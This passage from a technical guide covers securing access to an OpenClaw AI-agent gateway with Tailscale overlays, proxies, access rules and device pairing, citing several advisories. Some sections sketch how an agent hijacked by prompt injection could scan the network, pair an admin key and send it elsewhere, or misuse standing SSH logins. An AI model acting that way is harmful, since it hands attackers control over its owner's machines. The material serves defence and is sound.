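An overlay exposes very little for a stranger on the internet to attack. It has no public login page, whereas a proxy must accept connections from anyone, so anyone can try to exploit its flaws. An overlay also doesn't need rules for handling identity headers from an organisation's proxy, and mistakes in those rules can go unnoticed for months. Phone apps, command-line tools and nodes can use the overlay the same way browsers do. For one person's access, OpenClaw suggests Serve with loopback instead of an identity-aware proxy.

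Users need only a browser to connect through a proxy. A contractor whose laptop belongs to another company may not be allowed to install overlay software, but can still open a web page and log in. The organisation can stop a person's new logins by disabling one account, and the gateway receives each person's name, which a shared token would not provide. A proxy can also hide the gateway from unauthorised users. Some of the systems that Borchert and colleagues built used connectors that let authorised users reach internal resources and prevented others from discovering those resources.

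Device health is another reason to choose a proxy. If the proxy works with the organisation's device-management software, it can refuse a laptop that lacks current patches. Overlay membership by itself proves only which device is connecting, but some overlay products also check device health, so a buyer has to compare specific products.

Nodes are harder to put behind a proxy because nobody is at a server to fill in a login page. OpenClaw advises against opening an unguarded path for them. Unless the proxy can authenticate machines another way, a gateway with many nodes is easier to run on an overlay.

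Borchert and colleagues list the belief that zero trust suits only large organisations and requires significant investment among the obstacles to adoption. They describe zero trust as a set of principles for organisations of any size. Their own systems are weak evidence that it suits small organisations, as even the system with the fewest suppliers combined products from four companies. Taylor's example is closer to what a small team could manage, since everything runs on one host. But he uses Pomerium's hosted login service, which has sessions of about an hour and no uptime commitment, and he tells readers to replace it in production. They would then need an identity provider, a domain and a certificate. A company that already has all three would mainly need its administrators' time, while an individual would have to build a login system for one user.

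### One gateway for each trust boundary

Neither an overlay nor a proxy makes a gateway safe to share among people who distrust one another. With a proxy, the gateway can identify a request as coming from a contractor rather than an employee, but by default an unsandboxed agent working for the contractor can still search the employees' conversations.

OpenClaw's named operator roles limit what each teammate's connections can do, but OpenClaw describes them as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". Session identifiers don't separate users either, since they only determine which conversation a message belongs to. If anyone in a group would object to the others reading everything the agent can read or using every tool it has, the group needs more than one gateway.

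Two gateway processes under the same operating-system account can read each other's files, so they do not adequately separate the people or groups using them. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes an experimental tool called Fleet, which runs a complete gateway in a separate container for each person or group. Each container has its own credentials, stored data, messaging accounts and token. Fleet publishes each container's port only on the host's loopback address and puts each container on its own network, so containers cannot connect directly to one another. Fleet does not restrict outgoing traffic.

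The host's administrator can still read every group's data and tokens. OpenClaw recommends stronger container isolation or small virtual machines for riskier work. For hostile groups, or people who do not trust the same administrator, it recommends separately administered virtual or physical machines. Fleet's gateways use token authentication, so a team that wants OpenClaw to accept a proxy's identity headers has to set up its gateways without Fleet.

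### One person with a laptop, a phone and a home server

Suppose the gateway runs on a home server, and its owner wants to use it from a laptop and a phone while travelling. Binding the gateway to the home network would make it reachable only at home. An SSH tunnel would suit the laptop, but the router would have to forward a port and the phone would need its own tunnel. A proxy would need a public address and an identity provider, which is a lot of setup for one person.

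The overlay is the best choice here. The owner installs Tailscale on all three devices, keeps the gateway on loopback and turns on Serve. The home router forwards no ports. SSH remains useful for repairs, and the owner can limit it to connections through the overlay.

Accepting Tailscale's identity headers in place of a token is a worthwhile convenience if the server is dedicated to the gateway. If the server also runs a media server or other people's software, the owner should require the token. The token protects only against programs that cannot read the gateway's files, and an agent running unsandboxed under the owner's account may be able to read it.

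### A team of twelve with contractors

Now suppose the company has eight employees who trust one another and four contractors from two outside firms. The contractors use their own firms' laptops, and some cannot install software on them, so they need to connect through a browser. The company already has an identity provider. The need for browser access and the existing accounts both favour a proxy.

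However, the twelve should not share one gateway. The eight employees can use one, and each outside firm should have its own, with only the files and credentials for that firm's project. Each of the three gateways has its own proxy route and list of permitted accounts, and preferably its own virtual machine. The firewall in front of each gateway accepts connections only from the proxy.

The administrator repeats the list of eight accounts on the employees' gateway as a second check in case the proxy's policy is wrong. The proxy overwrites the scope header with read and write, so nobody gets admin access through it. The administrator changes the configuration on the machine itself. New browsers still need individual approval. Employees should not connect their personal laptops as nodes, since anyone with one of the eight accounts might then be able to run commands on them through an agent.

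The proxy can require employees' laptops to pass a health check because the company manages them. It probably cannot check contractors' laptops, which is another reason to keep sensitive credentials off the contractors' gateways. When a contractor leaves, the administrator disables the account at the identity provider, then closes any open connection and revokes the device at the gateway.

The choice of proxy would change if all twelve people had company laptops with an overlay already installed. Putting Serve in front of each gateway would then be simpler to run and would leave no public login page, though the company would still need three gateways.

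## Setting up a private overlay network

Each device on an overlay network has its own private address, whichever Wi-Fi or mobile network it is using. Tailscale builds its overlays on WireGuard, an encrypted-tunnel protocol that Donenfeld (2017) presented in *WireGuard* as a replacement for older, much larger VPN software. The Linux version has fewer than 4,000 lines of code, which makes it practical to audit.

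### How WireGuard identifies a device

WireGuard identifies a device only by its 32-byte public key, without usernames or passwords. Each device keeps its own private key and a table of the other devices it may talk to. The table maps each device's public key to the private addresses that device may use.

Suppose the gateway's table ties the phone's key to the address 10.0.0.2 and the laptop's key to 10.0.0.3. When the gateway sends a packet to 10.0.0.2, WireGuard looks up the address and encrypts the packet for the phone. When a packet arrives from the phone, WireGuard decrypts it and checks the source address inside. If that address is the laptop's, WireGuard drops the packet. A source address on the overlay therefore reliably identifies a device, which is often untrue on an ordinary network. Access rules and OpenClaw's identity check both depend on that reliability.

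Before sending data, two devices agree on temporary encryption keys in a single round trip. The phone's first message contains a new one-time public key, along with the phone's permanent public key and a timestamp, both encrypted so that only the gateway can read them. The gateway finds the permanent key in its table and replies with its own one-time public key. Each side combines its private keys with the other's public keys to derive the same two encryption keys, one for each direction. Devices in active use repeat this exchange about every two minutes. Someone who records the traffic and later steals the permanent keys still can't decrypt the recording, because the devices have erased the one-time keys.

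The gateway also stores the latest timestamp from each device and ignores any first message whose timestamp isn't newer, so an attacker can't disrupt a session by resending a recorded message.

WireGuard does not reply to packets that it can't authenticate. Every handshake message must include a short code computed with the recipient's public key. A scanner without that key can't produce a valid code, so the port looks the same as one that a firewall blocks. The scans that counted tens of thousands of OpenClaw login pages would have found nothing at a WireGuard port.

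The one exception is that a gateway under heavy load may reply to a stranger who has learned its public key and can therefore compute the code. The stranger must then prove its address, and still can't complete the handshake. Donenfeld accepts the exception because anyone who holds the key already knows that the device exists.

### What the coordination server does

WireGuard deliberately leaves key distribution to other software. Without such software, an owner with 12 devices would have to enter 11 keys on each, 132 entries in all, and update every device whenever one was replaced. Tailscale automates this. Each device generates its own key pair and uploads only the public key to a coordination server, which distributes it to the other devices (Tailscale, 2021).

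According to Tailscale's *Control and data planes*, the server gives a device only the keys of the devices the access rules let it reach. A device without permission to reach the gateway should therefore never receive the gateway's key, and WireGuard will not respond to that device.

The server stores the access rules and each device's addresses, operating system, software version and location, but it does not carry the traffic or hold anyone's private key. An identity provider such as Google or GitHub handles logins. If the server goes down, existing connections continue under the rules each device last received, but devices can't make new connections or receive rule changes. If an owner removes a stolen phone during an outage, the removal may not take effect immediately.

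The coordination server also helps devices behind home routers find each other. A home router shares one public address among its devices and lets packets in only as replies to something a device inside has sent. Two devices behind different routers therefore can't connect unaided, because each needs the other to send first and neither has an address to send to. APNIC's *How NAT traversal works* (2022) explains how a protocol called STUN gets around this. Each device contacts a public server, which reports the address and port that the packet appeared to come from. The devices exchange these details through the coordination server and both start sending. Each router then treats the other side's packets as replies, so the owner doesn't have to forward a port.

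If this fails, the devices send their packets through a relay, which Tailscale calls a DERP server. The packets stay encrypted, so the relay's operator can see which devices are communicating but not what they send. Tailscale's *Security Bulletins* describe a flaw, fixed in May 2025, in how these relays checked the secret they use among themselves. An attacker who worked out the secret could have disconnected the devices on a relay and listed them with their public keys and IP addresses. WireGuard relies on strangers not knowing these keys to avoid responding to them. The attacker could not have read the devices' traffic, and Tailscale found no evidence of abuse.

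### Hosting the server or doing without it

Someone who controls the coordination server could hand out an extra key, admitting a device the owner never approved. A Tailscale customer trusts the company not to do this or let an intruder do it.

Headscale is an open-source coordination server that owners run themselves and that works with Tailscale's ordinary apps. The owner controls the list of keys and the access rules, but has to keep the server patched and reachable from the internet. Most home users leave Tailscale's public relays in place, according to *How Headscale coordinates your mesh without Tailscale's servers* (2026), so they still depend partly on Tailscale. According to the release notes for Headscale's version 0.29 beta, the server rejects any policy that uses Funnel, the public counterpart of Serve. This limitation suits an agent gateway.

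NetBird is also built on WireGuard, and the owner can host its management server. Nebula, which Slack released in 2019, relies on certificates instead. The owner's certificate authority signs each device's key, private address and groups, while separate "lighthouse" servers only help devices find one another. An attacker who takes over a lighthouse still can't admit a new device without the authority's signing key. Anyone with that key can admit any number of devices, but the owner can keep it offline. OpenZiti grants access to named services rather than addresses. Its central controller, which the owner can host, determines which identities may use each service.

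Tailscale's *Tailcat* (2026) removes the coordination server. It makes the same encrypted connection between two machines, but the owner has to pass the connection details between them some other way. This could suit an occasional repair session, but it would be tedious for a phone in daily use.

For one person with a home server, Tailscale's hosted service is probably safer than self-hosting Headscale, because a neglected Headscale server is a bigger risk than relying on a company with staff to maintain its servers. The owner can also rely less on trusting Tailscale by requiring signatures for new devices, as explained below.

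### From enrolment to a working connection

The owner first installs Tailscale on the gateway's machine, the phone and the laptop, and logs in on each. Tailscale's *Manage access* describes an option that makes an administrator approve each new device before it gets any access, and the owner should turn this on at the start.

The gateway's machine should get a tag, which is a label that access rules can use in place of the owner's name. The machine can enrol with an auth key, a code that admits a device without an interactive login. A one-off key is safer than a reusable one because the server cancels it after use. However, Tailscale disclosed that until November 2025, several devices could register with the same one-off key if they presented it at nearly the same moment.

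The next step is to keep the gateway on loopback and turn on Serve, which in OpenClaw means setting the bind address to "loopback" and the Tailscale mode to "serve". The owner must also enable HTTPS for the Tailscale network. OpenClaw then opens a second loopback listener on a temporary port, and Tailscale forwards connections from the overlay to it. Programs on the gateway's own machine continue to use port 18789. If Tailscale has not connected when the gateway starts, OpenClaw waits up to 90 seconds for it.

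Other devices reach Serve on port 443, the standard port for HTTPS, so the access rule has to permit 443. An owner who permits only 18789 will be locked out. (Port 18789 would be right if the gateway listened directly on its overlay address.) A rule that lets two devices reach the gateway looks like this:

```json
{
  "tagOwners": { "tag:agent-gateway": ["autogroup:admin"] },
  "grants": [
    {
      "src": ["100.64.0.11", "100.64.0.12"],
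      "dst": ["tag:agent-gateway"],
      "ip":  ["tcp:443"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The two addresses belong to the phone and the laptop. Listing a username instead would admit every device on which that user has logged in, including one that a thief enrols with a stolen password.

### What the default policy allows

Adding this rule to a new Tailscale network changes nothing, because the default policy already permits everything. Tailscale's *Grant examples* shows that policy, which has a wildcard for the source, the destination and the ports. Tailscale's *Manage permissions using ACLs*, last checked in January 2026, also states that all devices on a new network can communicate. Tailscale describes its rules as "deny-by-default", which is true in that a device refuses whatever no rule accepts, but a new network starts with a rule that accepts everything.

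Tailscale's rules can only grant access, so a narrow rule can't override a broad one. The owner has to remove the wildcard rule. If they delete the whole rules section, Tailscale applies the permissive default again. To block everything, the owner must keep the section but leave it empty. The *ACL Policies* documentation for ionscale, another self-hosted coordination server, also describes new networks as open.

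Suppose the overlay has 12 devices, including the gateway's machine. Each can start a connection to the 11 others, which makes 12 × 11 = 132 one-way connections. If the rule above is the only one, two of these connections remain.

| Permitted connections | Default policy | Phone and laptop to the gateway only |
|---|---|---|
| Into the gateway's machine | 11 | 2 |
| Out of the gateway's machine | 11 | 0 |
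| Among the other 11 devices | 110 | 0 |
| Total | 132 | 2 |

Each of the 132 connections covers every port on the destination, while the remaining two each cover a single port. The owner will want a few more connections, perhaps from the laptop to a file server, and each needs its own rule. A computer that serves as a node connects to the gateway through the same port as the phone, so the owner adds that computer to the list of sources. The gateway does not need permission to open a connection to the node.

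The policy file can also contain tests. Tailscale's *Syntax reference for the tailnet policy file* shows how to list which connections must work and which must be blocked, so that a test fails if a later edit accidentally allows a connection that should be blocked. A good test for an agent gateway is that its tag can't reach the laptop.

The owner should then try connecting from the phone while it is off the home Wi-Fi, and again from a member device that the rule doesn't cover. The phone should load the control page, and the other device should fail to connect. A browser or node that connects may still need the gateway's own approval.

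### How OpenClaw checks a Tailscale login

With Serve, OpenClaw by default accepts a Tailscale login in place of its own token, once the local Tailscale program has confirmed whose device sent the request. This lookup protects against a flaw that Tailscale had in its proxy for Grafana, a dashboard program. The proxy identified users to Grafana through request headers. According to Tailscale, until May 2025 the proxy did not remove identity headers that senders had added to certain requests, so any member of the network could pose as someone else. A forged name alone would fail OpenClaw's check, because the lookup depends on the request's address. A program on the gateway's own machine might still be able to forge a matching name and address together.

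The documented check confirms that a name is genuine but does not compare it with a list of permitted users. On an overlay with several members, anyone whose device can reach port 443 could therefore log in to the control page without a token. The overlay's access rule has to restrict logins to the owner, and the default policy does not do this.

Nodes can't connect with a Tailscale login, and neither can clients that lack a device key. The gateway's HTTP interfaces don't accept Tailscale logins either. If they use a shared token or password, any request that presents it gets every default permission, including admin, even if the caller asks for fewer. A script that holds the token just to send the agent one daily message could therefore also change the gateway's configuration.

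Owners who run Tailscale's Serve command by hand and point it at port 18789 do not get this login. OpenClaw treats the connection like one from any other proxy and rejects it on protected routes unless the owner has listed the proxy as trusted.

### Serve is private and Funnel is public

Visitors who arrive through Funnel have no WireGuard key and the access rules don't cover them, so the gateway's password is the main protection left. OpenClaw will not start in Funnel mode without password authentication, and it requires the password even from overlay members who use the Funnel address.

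The choice between Serve and Funnel affected who could exploit a flaw that Tailscale fixed in 2026. One malformed web request could occupy a processor core on the receiving machine indefinitely. Anyone on the internet could send that request through Funnel, while Serve accepted it only from member devices with access to the machine.

Funnel works only on machines that the policy file allows to use it. The owner of a private gateway should check that the policy does not allow Funnel on the gateway's machine, so that nobody can publish the gateway by changing a single setting. Someone or something other than the owner might change that setting. OpenClaw suggests letting the account that runs the gateway manage Tailscale, so that it can start Serve without administrator rights. An unsandboxed agent usually runs under the same account and may be able to use the same permission.

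Permission to manage Tailscale has given accounts more power than it appears to. According to Tailscale, before version 1.98.9 an account with this permission could make Serve connect to privileged control channels on the machine, such as the one that controls Docker. Version 1.104.4 fixed similar weaknesses, one of which allowed a full takeover of the machine's Tailscale software.

### What a hijacked agent can reach

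The rule for the phone and laptop controls who can reach the gateway. The owner also has to consider what the gateway's machine can reach, because someone who hijacks the agent through prompt injection can run commands there. Under the default policy, the attacker can then try every port on the other 11 devices, including file shares and remote logins that the owner considered safe because only devices on the overlay could reach them.

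The gateway's tag keeps it from connecting to other devices as long as no rule lists the tag as a source. Each device enforces the rules on its own incoming connections, so an attacker with full control of the gateway's machine can't turn them off on other devices. However, a wildcard source includes the gateway, so if the owner later adds a rule letting all devices use a printer, the gateway can use it too.

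The tag also limits Taildrop, Tailscale's file-sending feature. Taildrop works between devices logged in to the same account regardless of the access rules, but a tagged machine should not count as one of the owner's devices.

Between October 2022 and April 2023, a bug in Tailscale's coordination server also removed a device's tags when someone logged it in again, giving it the identity of the person who had first added it. Tailscale found that this had happened on 189 networks. An agent gateway affected by such a bug would regain whatever access its owner's devices have. The policy test described above would not detect this, because it checks what the tag permits, not whether the machine still has it.

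The overlay's access rules do not cover connections over the local network or the internet. The agent's machine can still reach a television or a storage box over the home Wi-Fi, even if the rules block the box's overlay address. The agent can also still send files to a server on the internet. Blocking these routes requires a firewall on the machine or a separate network for it.

The gateway can also reach other machines through nodes. A node opens a connection to the gateway, and the gateway sends commands back over it. The overlay permits this traffic, so only the node's own execution policy can block a harmful command.

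### A stolen device or login account

A thief who steals an unlocked phone gets its WireGuard key, its overlay address and the OpenClaw app's tokens. Neither the overlay nor the gateway can tell the thief from the owner. The narrow rule at least limits the thief to one port on one machine. The owner should remove the phone from the Tailscale network and revoke its access at the gateway.

A thief could also copy the key from a device's disk and use it on another machine. In August 2025, Tailscale announced that its latest clients encrypted the file that holds the key, which makes the key much harder to copy. Owners should check that the file is encrypted on each device.

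Key expiry makes a device log in again after a set period. This removes forgotten devices, such as old laptops, from the network, but it is too slow to help much after a theft. Tailscale reported that in the winter of 2022–23, devices with expired keys could stay connected for up to 19 days if nothing else on the network had changed. If the gateway's own key expires while the owner is travelling, remote access stops until someone logs the gateway in again.

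Tailscale relies on Google, GitHub or another provider for logins. A stolen login account is worse than a stolen phone because the thief can use it to enrol new devices. Device approval stops a thief who has only an ordinary member's account. It does little for someone who runs a network alone, because the thief then has the administrator's account and can approve the new device and rewrite the access rules. Such an owner should protect the login account with a hardware security key or another strong second factor.

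Closing a former employee's work account may not remove them from the network, either. In December 2023 the security company Truffle Security disclosed that employees could use a variant of their work address to create a personal Google account that their employer could not see or delete. Tailscale treated these accounts as members of the employer's network, so someone who had left the company could have stayed connected. Tailscale blocked the accounts on the day it learned of the problem.

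### When the provider is at fault

An overlay network can put strangers together even when its encryption is intact, as one failure in Tailscale's bulletins shows. Tailscale assigned new users to networks by the domain of their email address. This works for a company, where everyone at the same domain is a colleague, but not for a public email provider. Tailscale therefore kept a list of public providers and gave each of their users a separate network. No complete list exists, so users of a provider missing from Tailscale's ended up sharing one network.

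On 22 May 2025 a Reddit user reported an unexpected member on their Tailscale network. This was dangerous because the default policy let strangers on the same network reach every open port on one another's devices. Tailscale counted 664 shared domains among the 166,488 it had seen. It had already split up the networks of 534 over the years, and it split up the other 130 within days. It knew of no one who had exploited the problem, but warned that there might be more shared domains it hadn't found.

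In a similar incident in May 2022, an error put 44 people with new gmail.com accounts, and their 59 devices, on one network for just over two hours. Tailscale found six connections between different users' devices. Four were simple connectivity checks, and two probably came from a gaming program looking for other players.

These incidents came before OpenClaw's release, but a gateway on such a network today would be at serious risk. With Serve and the default settings, a stranger would have a valid Tailscale login and permission to reach port 443, which appears to be all the control page requires. Owners can check their network's name in Tailscale's admin console. If it is an email address, the network is personal. If it is the bare domain of a public email provider, they should ask Tailscale to split up the network.

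After the Reddit report, Tailscale made new networks require an administrator's approval for each new user, but it did not change existing ones. The reported problem did not affect networks that already required approval for users or devices, or that had suitably restrictive access rules. Another flaw, which Tailscale fixed in 2024, let outsiders on the same local network as certain Linux machines connect to devices on the overlay, but only if the overlay's rules accepted any source, as the default rules did.

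A more recent flaw undermined the advice to keep a gateway on loopback. The Tailscale Services feature gives a database or other program its own address on the overlay. Before version 1.98.9, a machine hosting such a service could accept connections on ports it had not advertised and pass them to any program listening on the same port on loopback. Anyone allowed to use the service could therefore have reached an agent gateway on that machine at port 18789. This is a good reason to require the gateway's own login even on loopback, and to let Tailscale update automatically.

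### Signed membership

Device approval is a setting on the coordination server, so it can't protect against someone who controls that server. Tailscale's *Tailnet Lock whitepaper* describes a defense in which the owner of a tailnet (Tailscale's word for one customer's overlay network) chooses some trusted devices as signers. The coordination server still distributes each new device's public key, but the other devices refuse to communicate with the new device until a signer has signed its key. The signing keys never reach Tailscale, so an intruder there can't produce a valid signature.

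The lock also helps a person whose login account has been stolen. The thief can enrol a laptop and approve it, but the laptop can't connect to anything until one of the signing devices signs it. The gateway's machine is a poor choice of signer, because a hijacked agent might be able to sign a new device. The owner's laptop and a second device kept at home would be better.

Tailscale's *Tailnet Lock* lists the feature as available on the Personal and Enterprise plans, so a small company on another plan may not have it. Turning the lock off requires a secret that Tailscale generates during setup, and Tailscale suggests keeping it in a password manager or printing it and storing it in a safe. The owner can also give Tailscale's support staff a separate secret. That would help if the owner lost theirs, but the owner would again have to place some of the trust in Tailscale that the lock was meant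 to make unnecessary.

The signatures cover membership but not access rules, so someone who controlled the coordination server could still give existing members more access, for example by letting the gateway's machine connect to the laptop.

Before Tailscale 1.90.8, a device without a folder for storing the lock's list of signers skipped the signature check instead of reporting an error. Two unsigned devices with this flaw could communicate with each other, although correctly configured devices still rejected them. Tailscale saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Its standard apps and Linux packages set up storage automatically, but an owner who runs Tailscale in a container has to specify the folder. The command `tailscale lock status` shows whether a device is enforcing the lock.

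## Pairing devices with the gateway

An overlay network controls which devices can reach the gateway's port, but not what a device may do after it connects. Suppose the owner mounts a tablet on the kitchen wall for talking to the agent. The tablet needs the same overlay rule as the owner's laptop, allowing access to one port on one machine. The gateway's shared secret can't distinguish between them either, because both devices use the same one.

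Device pairing gives each device its own key and permissions. OpenClaw's *QR* describes an option for voice devices. With this option, a tablet can read and talk, but it can't change the configuration or use the general write functions. If the tablet goes missing, the owner can withdraw its access without affecting any other device.

### From a new key to a token

OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* describes how a device identifies itself. The *OpenClaw Access Control Reference*, an outside description of the code from early 2026, adds details of the cryptography. A device that is new to the gateway goes through these steps:

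1. The device creates a key pair for Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. Its device ID is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the public key, so nobody can use another device's ID without that device's private key.
2. The device connects and signs the gateway's random one-time value together with the time, its ID, and the role and scopes it wants. The newest format also includes the platform. Anyone who altered the request on the way would invalidate the signature. In the early 2026 code, the gateway also rejected signatures more than two minutes off its own clock.
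3. The gateway stores the request and refuses access. The request expires after five minutes.
4. An operator compares the request with what they expect and approves it by its ID.
5. The device reconnects, and the gateway issues a token that is valid only for that device, that role and the approved scopes.

On later connections, the device presents the token and signs a new random value with its private key, so a copied token should be of little use without the key. However, a program running under the same user account can usually read both the token and the key.

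If a remote device later requests a broader role or more scopes, the gateway leaves the existing approval unchanged and creates a new request. OpenClaw's device list shows the requested access next to the approved access so the operator can see what would change.

Approvers can't grant more than they hold themselves. The rules in OpenClaw's description of scopes and in OpenClaw's *Node pairing* come to this:

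| Request | What the approver needs |
|---|---|
| An operator device that wants read, write or approvals | Pairing, plus each scope the device wants |
| An operator device that wants admin | Admin |
| A device that wants to be a node | Admin |
| Ordinary commands on a paired node | Pairing and write |
| Shell commands, browser access or file listing on a paired node | Pairing and admin |

A paired device without admin can see and manage only its own entry, so in practice the owner approves new devices from a device that has admin or on the gateway's own machine.

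### A node needs a second approval

Pairing a computer as a node lets it connect, but the agent can't use it yet. Since version 2026.3.31, the gateway has blocked every command on a new node until an operator approves the list of commands the node offers. If the node later adds shell commands to its list, the agent can keep using the old commands but can't use the new ones until an operator approves them.

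These requests don't expire, and they survive restarts. They stay pending until someone approves or rejects them, the node changes its list, or someone removes the node. A pending request grants nothing, but if an owner finds one that is weeks old and doesn't remember what caused it, the safest response is to reject it.

Approving shell commands is a significant decision because the node's own execution policy allows every command without a confirmation prompt by default. An owner who wants the agent to run only a few programs on the office computer should set that limit on the computer before approving the request.

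### What a setup code contains

OpenClaw uses a setup code, usually a QR code, so that users don't have to type keys into a phone. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, the code contains the gateway's address, sometimes with alternative addresses, and a bootstrap token that works once and expires after ten minutes. The code is in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse.

The code is therefore a temporary password. Whoever presents it first can enrol a device, and a photo of the screen is enough. It should not appear in a screenshot, a support request or a group chat. A device stays enrolled after the code expires, so cancelling the code does not remove a thief's device. If the gateway rejects the owner's phone because someone has already used the code, the owner should check the device list immediately.

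SOUL.md's *Your OpenClaw setup QR code had your gateway credentials in it*, a newsletter issue from 13 March 2026, reported that setup codes contained the gateway's permanent shared credentials before version 2026.3.12. Updating the software does not invalidate leaked credentials, so anyone who shared an image of an old code should change the gateway's token or password.

Since then, the default permissions have broadened. Under OpenClaw's earlier instructions, a setup code gave the phone an operator token without admin. The current default includes admin if the connection is encrypted. OpenClaw's developers point out that a setup code never grants the pairing scope, but admin includes all other operator scopes, so a phone with admin can still approve more devices.

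Anyone who steals such a phone can rewrite the gateway's configuration. The owner can prevent this by choosing "Limited access" when creating the code, which withholds admin access. OpenClaw recommends full access, but limited access is the better choice for a phone that its owner carries everywhere and rarely uses for administration.

OpenClaw grants only limited access over an unencrypted local connection, because someone watching the network could copy the bootstrap token and use it before the phone does. That person could still give the agent tasks, so encryption is worth setting up before pairing.

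### Enrolling a phone

Suppose the gateway runs on a home server behind Tailscale Serve, the phone is already on the overlay, and the owner's laptop has admin access. On the laptop, the owner opens the device settings in the control page, clicks "Connect a device", chooses limited access and creates a setup code. The owner then opens the gateway settings in the OpenClaw app on the phone and scans the code. The phone creates its key pair, connects through the overlay, signs the gateway's random value and presents the bootstrap token.

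If the phone runs the official app and its details match the setup code, the gateway approves it automatically, without showing an approval screen. In effect, the owner gave approval by creating the code. A modified app could presumably report the same details as the official one, so the approval really depends on having the code. The owner should check the device list straight afterwards, which should show exactly one new entry, with limited access.

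If the app is unofficial or the details don't match, a request appears and the owner has five minutes to review it. OpenClaw's Mac app shows the name, platform, source address and requested access on one panel, and highlights requests for admin or shell commands. The owner should check the following:

- The request arrived just after the owner scanned the code, and no other new request is waiting.
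- The source address is the phone's overlay address, which the owner can look up in the Tailscale app. This is better evidence than the name and platform, which the device reports about itself.
- The phone asks to be a node and an operator, and its operator scopes do not include admin. The limited set contains read, write, approvals and permission to read the voice settings with their secrets.
- The request ID in the approval command is the one the owner has just reviewed. If a device tries again with a different key, role or set of scopes, its request gets a new ID.

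After approval, the app's gateway page should show "Limited". If a request for the phone's commands appears as well, the owner reviews it separately.

An optional plugin can also create the code in a Telegram chat when the owner sends `/pair` to the bot. This helps when the laptop is out of reach, but for ten minutes anyone who can read the chat can use the code. The command `/pair cleanup` cancels unused codes.

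### Approval without a person

OpenClaw can approve some other devices without asking anyone. Besides accepting a Tailscale login from browsers, it has four routes that rest on different evidence:

| Route | Evidence | Default | What the gateway approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same machine | The connection comes from loopback with no sign of a proxy | On | New devices, and broader access for existing ones |
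| SSH check | The gateway reads the device's exact public key over SSH | On | New nodes and their first list of commands |
| Listed addresses | The source address | Off | New nodes, but not their commands |
| Trusted proxy | The user's login at the proxy | Off | New browsers and apps as operators, and more scopes up to a set limit |

OpenClaw treats connections through an SSH tunnel as local, like those from the same machine. Its developers argue that someone with ordinary SSH access can already read the gateway's shared token. This is true of a full login, but the developers name SSH keys that permit only port forwarding and Macs with several users as exceptions. Owners can turn off automatic approval of local connections with the `autoApproveLocal` setting.

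The defence is weaker when other programs relay connections. The gateway stops treating a connection as local if it carries a proxy's headers, but a plain tunnel adds none, so a remote visitor who comes through one looks local but still needs a valid login. An outsider can also reach loopback through the owner's browser, as in the ClawJacked attack.

An unsandboxed agent on the gateway's machine also counts as local. An attacker who hijacked it could create a key, pair it with admin access and send the private key elsewhere. The attacker would still need a network path to the gateway to use that key, which is a good reason to keep the overlay's rules narrow. Turning off local approval would not reliably stop this, because the agent may be able to run the approval command itself.

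When a new node connects from a private address, the gateway checks its identity over SSH. It logs in to that address without a password prompt, and only if it already has the machine's host key. It then gets the node's identity from the OpenClaw program there and approves the pairing request only if the device ID and public key match exactly. The approval includes shell commands if the node offers them.

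OpenClaw's developers close reports that call this default a vulnerability. They argue that the gateway never approves a device based on its network location alone, and that a key matches only if it is under the operator's account on a machine the operator controls. This argument is sound against a stranger on the home Wi-Fi, who can't make the operator's computer report the stranger's key.

A matching key shows that the operator can log in to the computer, but not that the operator consents to the agent running commands on it. A colleague who shares the account, or malware, could have started the node program. Checking the key also requires the gateway to have a standing SSH login to the other machine, and a hijacked agent could use that login without any pairing.

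Owners who followed the advice to block connections from the gateway to the rest of the overlay have also blocked this check there, and should leave it blocked. A node that connects through Serve should not qualify anyway, because OpenClaw excludes proxied connections. The default therefore matters most on home and office networks where the gateway listens directly. Owners there can set `sshVerify` to false and approve their few nodes by hand.

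An owner can list addresses from which the gateway accepts new nodes. OpenClaw's example, 192.168.1.0/24, covers 256 addresses, and on a home network one of them could belong to a guest's laptop. The developers defend the feature on the grounds that it is off by default and never approves operators or broader access. A person also still has to approve the node's commands, which limits the damage from a mistake. An address is much better evidence of a device's identity if the gateway listens on its overlay address and the list contains single overlay addresses, because WireGuard ties each of those to a key.

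OpenClaw can accept a login through a trusted identity-aware proxy in place of an operator's approval of a device. Devices approved this way get the read, write, approvals and questions scopes by default. If the administrator adds admin to that list, anyone who can log in through the proxy can enrol a device with full control, and a device that requests no scopes gets admin automatically. OpenClaw's security audit reports this setting as critical. A safer option grants admin to named users for each session without storing it on their devices.

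For the team of twelve, automatic approval would save the administrator a little work whenever someone changed browsers, but it would also let a thief enrol a browser with only a stolen company login. With so few people, approving each browser by hand is worth the effort.

### Permission errors in the pairing code

Several flaws in 2026 let people skip pairing or approve more than they should have. In each case the attacker first needed some access, such as the shared secret or permission to message the agent.

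GitLab's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026) describes a flaw in which the gateway granted requested scopes before anyone had approved them. A client that had the shared secret and presented a new, unapproved key could therefore give itself any operator scope, including admin. OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* lists versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24 as affected and rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10. The moderate score makes sense because OpenClaw treats anyone with the shared secret as a trusted operator.

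Vulners' *OpenClaw has a Trusted-proxy Control UI pairing bypass* describes a bug in which the gateway, in trusted-proxy mode, skipped the device check for any client that identified itself as the control page. The gateway did not check that the client was connecting as an operator, so an authenticated client could use that name to connect as an unpaired node and reach functions meant for nodes.

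The most serious error was in the chat command `/pair approve`. According to GitLab's *GHSA-hc5h-pmr3-3497* (2026), it called the approval function without passing on the approver's own scopes, so the function could not check the request against them. Someone with the pairing scope but not admin could approve a device for more access than they had themselves. OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) rates the bug 9.4, or critical. The word "reopened" in the advisory's title suggests that the developers had fixed a similar problem before.

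GitLab's *GHSA-xrq9-jm7v-g9h7* (2026) describes a flaw that let a paired device with limited pairing permission list all of the gateway's pairing records and act on other devices' requests. The device could not exceed its existing scope limit. The advisory lists the severity as low, although the accompanying score of 5.4 counts as medium. Version 2026.4.20 fixed the flaw.

Until version 2026.5.4, people who were only allowed to command the agent by chat could also create setup codes. The `/pair` command did not require them to be an owner or to hold the admin or pairing scope, according to GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-32905* (2026) reports that the resulting credentials lasted until someone removed them by hand. Taking someone off the messaging allowlist would therefore have left their device enrolled.

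Both chat errors came through the plugin that provides `/pair`. An owner who can use the control page has little need for the plugin and can turn it off.

### How people approve an attacker's device

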